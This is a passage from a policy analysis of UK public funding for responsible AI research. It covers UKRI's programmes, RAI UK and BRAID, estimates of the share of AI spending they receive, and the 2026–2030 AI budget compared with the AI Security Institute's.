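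Half of those attending the symposium were postdoctoral researchers or students, and 7% (about 24 people) were full professors. This is a good mix for starting collaborations, but not for deciding which programme should drop a subject. The organisers also invited papers that researchers had already published. Two teams can discover at such a symposium that they have been working on the same problem, but only after UKRI has funded both.

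The second symposium took place in Edinburgh on 24 and 25 November 2026 and, unlike the first, had a hub in charge. UKAIRS lists the APRIL hub and the university's Generative AI Lab as hosts, and RAI UK as one of several collaborators. According to UKAIRS's *Call for Submissions*, the first symposium was limited to people with UKRI funding, but the second was open to researchers at all UK universities.

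The UKAIRS programme included an address from UKRI, a session on the two new Fundamental AI Research Labs, and a panel chaired by AHRC's head of AI and digital. It also shows how hard it is to mix disciplines, even at an event set up to do so. On the first afternoon, the organisers scheduled the session on responsible AI, ethics and governance at the same time as the one on clinical prediction, so anyone building tools for hospitals had to choose between them.

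### One AI programme

UKRI is now trying to coordinate research before it awards funding. Under its delivery plan for 2026–27, it is replacing separate council programmes in areas such as AI with a single priority programme for each area. Staff from several councils run each programme, and one senior official is responsible for it. For AI, that official is Charlotte Deane, who also heads EPSRC.

One official can compare two similar calls before either opens, which a symposium cannot do. But the new structure could replace overlap between councils with overlap between sectors. RAI UK's Keystone projects cover health and social care, law enforcement and financial services, according to the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024). UKRI could now also fund work in each of these areas through another programme. It has a priority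 programme for life sciences and another for professional and financial services, which plans three new schemes to support the use of AI. A separate fund for government missions covers confidence in policing and justice.

UKRI published its first AI strategy, the *UKRI AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework*, on 19 February 2026. For responsible and trustworthy AI, UKRI sets three aims for 2031:

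- AI systems in regulated sectors that are demonstrably safe, fair and accountable
- policy and regulation that draw on better evidence from UKRI-funded studies
- a shared leading role for the UK in global standards for "safer, greener AI"

UKRI plans to bring researchers, regulators and users of AI together in single funding programmes. It will fund technical work, such as explaining a model's decisions and reducing bias, and research on the social side of using AI. It also plans to give its AI projects tools and training in responsible development, "mandated where appropriate". This could be a stronger requirement than EPSRC placed on the hubs, depending on how often UKRI decides a mandate is appropriate.

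None of the three aims has a numerical target, so it will be hard to tell in 2031 whether UKRI has met them. The delivery plan does set one for AI training in general, which at least 90% of UKRI-funded doctoral students should be able to take.

UKRI mentions neither RAI UK nor BRAID in the framework. In the delivery plan it names BRAID twice, once as the provider of responsible AI training for small businesses and once in a list of major AHRC programmes that might receive more money. It does not mention RAI UK there, although RAI UK is the larger programme. UKRI describes the plan as a set of examples, not a full account, so the omission does not mean that it has decided against RAI UK.

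### RAI UK after March 2028

Neither UKRI nor RAI UK appears to have announced an extension of the grant or a successor by late November 2026, when RAI UK was advertising events up to March 2027. A University of Southampton job advertisement, *Research Fellow in Responsible AI Translation* (2026), is for a post that ends on the same day as the grant, "with potential for extension". Universities often use this phrase for fixed-term jobs, so it is weak evidence of new funding.

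A successor would fit the framework well, since RAI UK already connects researchers with regulators and users of AI. UKRI could also divide the work among its sector programmes. BRAID will probably run for another year or so, but it could not take over the Keystone projects' technical research without a much larger budget and a different remit.

The symposium that RAI UK started already has other hosts, so it could continue without RAI UK. The NHS champions network and the International Ambassadors Council, a group of foreign and British advisers that RAI UK launched in October 2025, depend on RAI UK more directly and would probably need a new sponsor.

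## How much of the money goes to responsible AI

UKRI does not publish a figure for its spending on responsible AI. In December 2025 it set a budget for AI as a whole up to March 2030, but it did not divide the money among the six priorities it later chose for its AI framework, one of which is responsible AI. Its delivery plan for 2026–27 lists amounts for programmes in other sectors, such as £59 million for new materials and £15 million for offshore wind, but none for any of the AI priorities.

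Ministers have given Parliament only overall totals for AI spending. PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023) reports the total given after the former health secretary Matt Hancock asked what departments planned to spend on AI and four other technologies in the coming year. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the minister Feryal Clark put UKRI's allocation to AI research at over £1 billion. Clark named RAI UK and BRAID among the recipients but gave no amount for either.

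In March 2026 the government was asked how it would measure UKRI's progress on the framework. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed a regularly updated delivery plan, a quarterly scorecard and an annual review. UKRI could use any of these to report spending by priority, but Narayan did not promise that it would.

### An estimate for awards up to 2025

An estimate therefore has to start from the amounts funders and universities have announced for each scheme. The narrow count below includes only dedicated funding: RAI UK, BRAID and the earlier Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme.

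The broad count adds four centres from larger schemes. Two are the doctoral centres at York and Edinburgh that are plainly about safe or responsible AI. The other two are the hubs most clearly connected to responsible AI, which are CHAI, which aims to develop explainable AI for healthcare, and INFORMED-AI, which UKRI says should produce trustworthy systems. UKRI did not announce a separate amount for each centre, so the broad count uses averages of £8.9 million per hub (£80 million divided by nine) and £9.75 million per doctoral centre (£117 million divided by 12). York's actual grant is £8.05 million, £1.7 million less than the average.

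| Scheme | Announced (£ million) | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAI UK | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| BRAID | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| AI research hubs | 80.0 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Doctoral centres (2023 round) | 117.0 | 0 | 19.5 |
| Turing AI fellowships, 2019–2024 | 66.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 100.0 | 0 | 0 |
| BridgeAI | 100.0 | 0 | 0 |
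| **Total** | **546.9** | **83.9 (15%)** | **121.2 (22%)** |

Trustworthy Autonomous Systems makes up about two fifths of the narrow count. Without it, the count falls to the £50.9 million for RAI UK and BRAID, or 9% of the total. It seems odd to count RAI UK but not this programme, since UKRI put "trustworthy" in its name and RAI UK took over many of its people. The case for leaving it out is that getting a drone to fly safely is a much narrower aim than RAI UK's.

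The broad count could also rise to £181 million, a third of the total. The three borderline doctoral centres would add £29 million. The National Edge AI Hub, which works on security, and the generative models hub, which works on reliability, would add £18 million. The six Turing AI fellowships with a stated link to safety, responsibility or trust would add £13 million, at the scheme's average of £2.2 million each. But the count would then include a lot of robot engineering and some ultrasound imaging, and "responsible AI" would mean little more than AI that works properly.

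UKRI itself has grouped awards this loosely. In 2023 the Science Media Centre, which arranges press briefings on science, listed RAI UK alongside a network on digital technology and society, a programme run with the Ada Lovelace Institute, and a fellowship on AI in medical imaging. The fellowship covers ethics and trustworthiness, but its main subject is how people and machines can make decisions together from scans.

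Other uncertainties have less effect on the narrow share. It falls to about 14% if RAI UK's cash value is £25 million to £30 million, and by about the same amount if BRAID is worth £8.5 million, which seems to have been its starting budget. The £8.5 million figure comes from a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Research*, which also mentions £100 million for the doctoral centres that opened in 2019. Adding those centres to the total would lower the narrow share to 13%. Counting UKRI's £19 million for 21 projects on trustworthy and responsible AI would raise it to 18%, provided that none of the money belongs to a scheme already in the table.

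### Where double counting creeps in

RAI UK's grant is the easiest to count twice because RAI UK awards so much of it to others as grants. Its £35 million already includes the £17 million or more it has put into projects. Listing the Keystone projects as separate awards would therefore count £10.5 million twice. The £35 million also includes the £4 million that the University of Southampton reported in May 2024.

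UKRI's headline packages overlap with the individual schemes. The package UKRI announced in June 2023 covered RAI UK and two Turing AI fellows. The fellows' £8 million is probably also included in the £66 million for fellowships. The £100 million package UKRI announced in February 2024 included BRAID's scoping studies and the £80 million for the hubs. The Technology Missions Fund does not belong in the table because it is a source of money for RAI UK and BridgeAI, not a separate scheme.

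A funding package is also a poor total for calculating this share, because it includes only what UKRI chose to announce on the same day. Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023) described RAI UK as part of more than £50 million in funding, and RAI UK received 57% of that package.

Counting money from businesses, such as the £110 million that partners promised the 2023 doctoral centres, would also overstate public spending.

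### Checking the total

The UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS) named all eight schemes in the table when it described UKRI's investments over the previous five years, which "now account for over £300m". As a check, RAI UK's original £31 million is at most about 10% of that total, or 12% including the later £4 million.

The eight schemes add up to far more than £300 million, so the organisers must have left something out. They most likely left out the Alan Turing Institute and BridgeAI, the two schemes least like an ordinary research grant. The other six add up to £346.9 million, which fits "over £300m" well. The organisers' sentence is ambiguous, though, and the £300 million could refer only to the fellowships and other grants at the end of their list.

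Clark's figure of over £1 billion, at the other extreme, probably includes many ordinary grants that researchers won outside the national schemes. Clark did not say what period it covers.

| Total used | Narrow count (£83.9 million) | Broad count (£121.2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Six schemes, £346.9 million | 24% | 35% |
| All eight schemes, £546.9 million | 15% | 22% |
| Clark's figure, over £1 billion | At most 8% | At most 12% |

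Dedicated funding is therefore between a seventh and a quarter of the money in the large national schemes, but probably less than a tenth of everything UKRI spends on AI. The second share excludes any responsible AI work within ordinary grants, which nobody seems to have measured.

### The budget for 2026 to 2030

UKRI plans to spend £1,584 million on AI over the four years from April 2026, more than on any other industrial sector in its budget. Most of it comes under "strategic government and societal priorities", UKRI's heading for research with a set purpose. The rest is to help companies grow.

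| £ million | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic priorities | 143 | 254 | 340 | 397 | 1,133 |
| Innovative companies | 101 | 109 | 115 | 127 | 452 |
| Both | 244 | 363 | 455 | 524 | 1,584 |

Some rows and columns do not add up exactly because UKRI rounded its figures.

The £1,584 million is about 4% of UKRI's £38.6 billion budget. It includes some work that UKRI will do on behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds UKRI. It excludes £750 million for a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh and any money that AI projects win in the councils' open competitions. EPSRC alone has £1,170 million for research that applicants propose themselves. In the foreword to the framework, UKRI's Charlotte Deane described the targeted funding as "only part" of UKRI's investment in AI.

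UKRI would have to spend about £240 million of the new budget on responsible AI to keep the 15% share from the earlier estimate. That is almost three times the narrow count, and UKRI has announced nothing close to it. RAI UK's share looks certain to shrink. If its planned £5 million a year comes from the strategic line, its share of that line will fall from 3.5% in 2026–27 to 2% the year after because the line is growing so fast.

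UKRI says it has reorganised its spending so thoroughly that its new figures, including the AI budget, cannot be compared with earlier budgets or with its past spending on each sector or through each council. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) noted that UKRI would stop confirming overall settlements for the councils. UKRI publishes a council breakdown only for curiosity-driven research. It also treats the budget as a guide and expects actual spending to differ.

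The day after the budget came out, the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research funding, asked UKRI in *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) to make more effort to allow comparison with past funding, because otherwise no one can see how public investment in each area is changing. The complaint is fair, since UKRI knows which grants it paid in 2024 and could sort them under the new headings even if every programme changed its name. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the £143 million for 2026–27 is a rise or a cut.

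AI's share of the whole strategic budget grows from 7% to 18% over the four years. CaSE calculated that this share would grow from 15% to 32%, but its figures are AI's share of the money for industrial sectors, which is only about half of the strategic budget. CaSE also pointed out that UKRI had not explained how it decided the amounts for each sector.

A parliamentary committee asked for a more detailed breakdown of the government's £86 billion research budget, but a minister replied with the same broad categories in a letter on the UK Parliament website.

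### One call, two possible labels

A breakdown by priority would be hard to interpret even if UKRI published one, as the first competition under the new AI programme shows. In August 2026 UKRI invited proposals for research on explainable AI under the title *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*. The competition offers up to £10 million over two years. UKRI will pay at most £482,000 per project, so there should be money for at least 20. Applications closed on 20 October, and the projects are due to start on 1 February 2027.

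UKRI lists explainability under responsible AI and again under technology development, where it wants the UK to lead the world in explainable systems. The text of the call supports either classification, because UKRI argues both that worries about transparency, bias and accountability are holding back the use of AI and that explainable AI could open up new markets.

The choice of label hardly affects the AI budget, since £10 million is about 0.6% of it, but that sum equals 12% of the dedicated funding in the narrow count. A few decisions like this could make responsible AI look like a growing priority or a neglected one, with no change in what researchers do.

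Counting the whole £10 million as responsible AI would also obscure what kind of responsible AI research UKRI is funding. This call excludes projects that are mostly social science, law, policy or ethics. A team could win money for a better way to calculate how uncertain a model is about a face match, but would probably have to apply elsewhere to study whether magistrates understand that uncertainty, which is much closer to the work of PROBabLE Futures. Lawyers and social scientists might then see a rise in funding that they could not apply for.

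### Counting projects instead of pounds

Chen and colleagues examined grants for 3,287 social science projects to see which AI methods the researchers used and whether concerns about responsible AI appeared. Machine learning was the most common method, and generative AI was among the fastest growing.

This is useful evidence about what researchers pay attention to, but it cannot show what share of spending goes to responsible AI, because a £20,000 project and a £2 million project each count once. A project that mentions fairness might also spend its whole budget on the subject or almost none of it.

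UKRI's application forms make mentions of responsible AI an even less reliable measure. In the explainable-AI call, every applicant has to discuss ethics and responsible innovation or explain why they see no such issues. A search of full applications would therefore find these terms in almost all of them. But UKRI usually publishes only a short summary of each project, so a search of public records could miss work described elsewhere in the form.

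Chen and colleagues propose that UKRI evaluate responsible AI throughout a project, using six principles that include anticipation, inclusivity and transparency. That would be a better test of how well researchers do the work. To find out what the work costs, UKRI would need to ask for information such as each grant holder's estimate of the staff time spent on it.

### The AI Security Institute

Outside UKRI, the government also funds work on AI risks. The largest comparable budget belongs to the AI Security Institute, which is part of DSIT (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). DSIT gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and planned another £240 million over the four years to March 2030, or £60 million a year (DSIT, 2025).

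HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, includes an additional £120 million for the institute. If that covers the same four years, the institute will have £360 million, an average of £90 million a year. Even the original £60 million for a single year is more than RAI UK and BRAID have together received for five or six years of work.

UKRI's total should not include the institute's money, although some of that money reaches the same universities through the systemic safety grants. The institute also spends its budget on different work, mainly testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, while RAI UK is more likely to study what happens when a police force or a hospital buys an ordinary model.

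The Treasury's package also includes one item close to RAI UK's work, £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industries. That is more than RAI UK's average of about £7 million a year for all its subjects.
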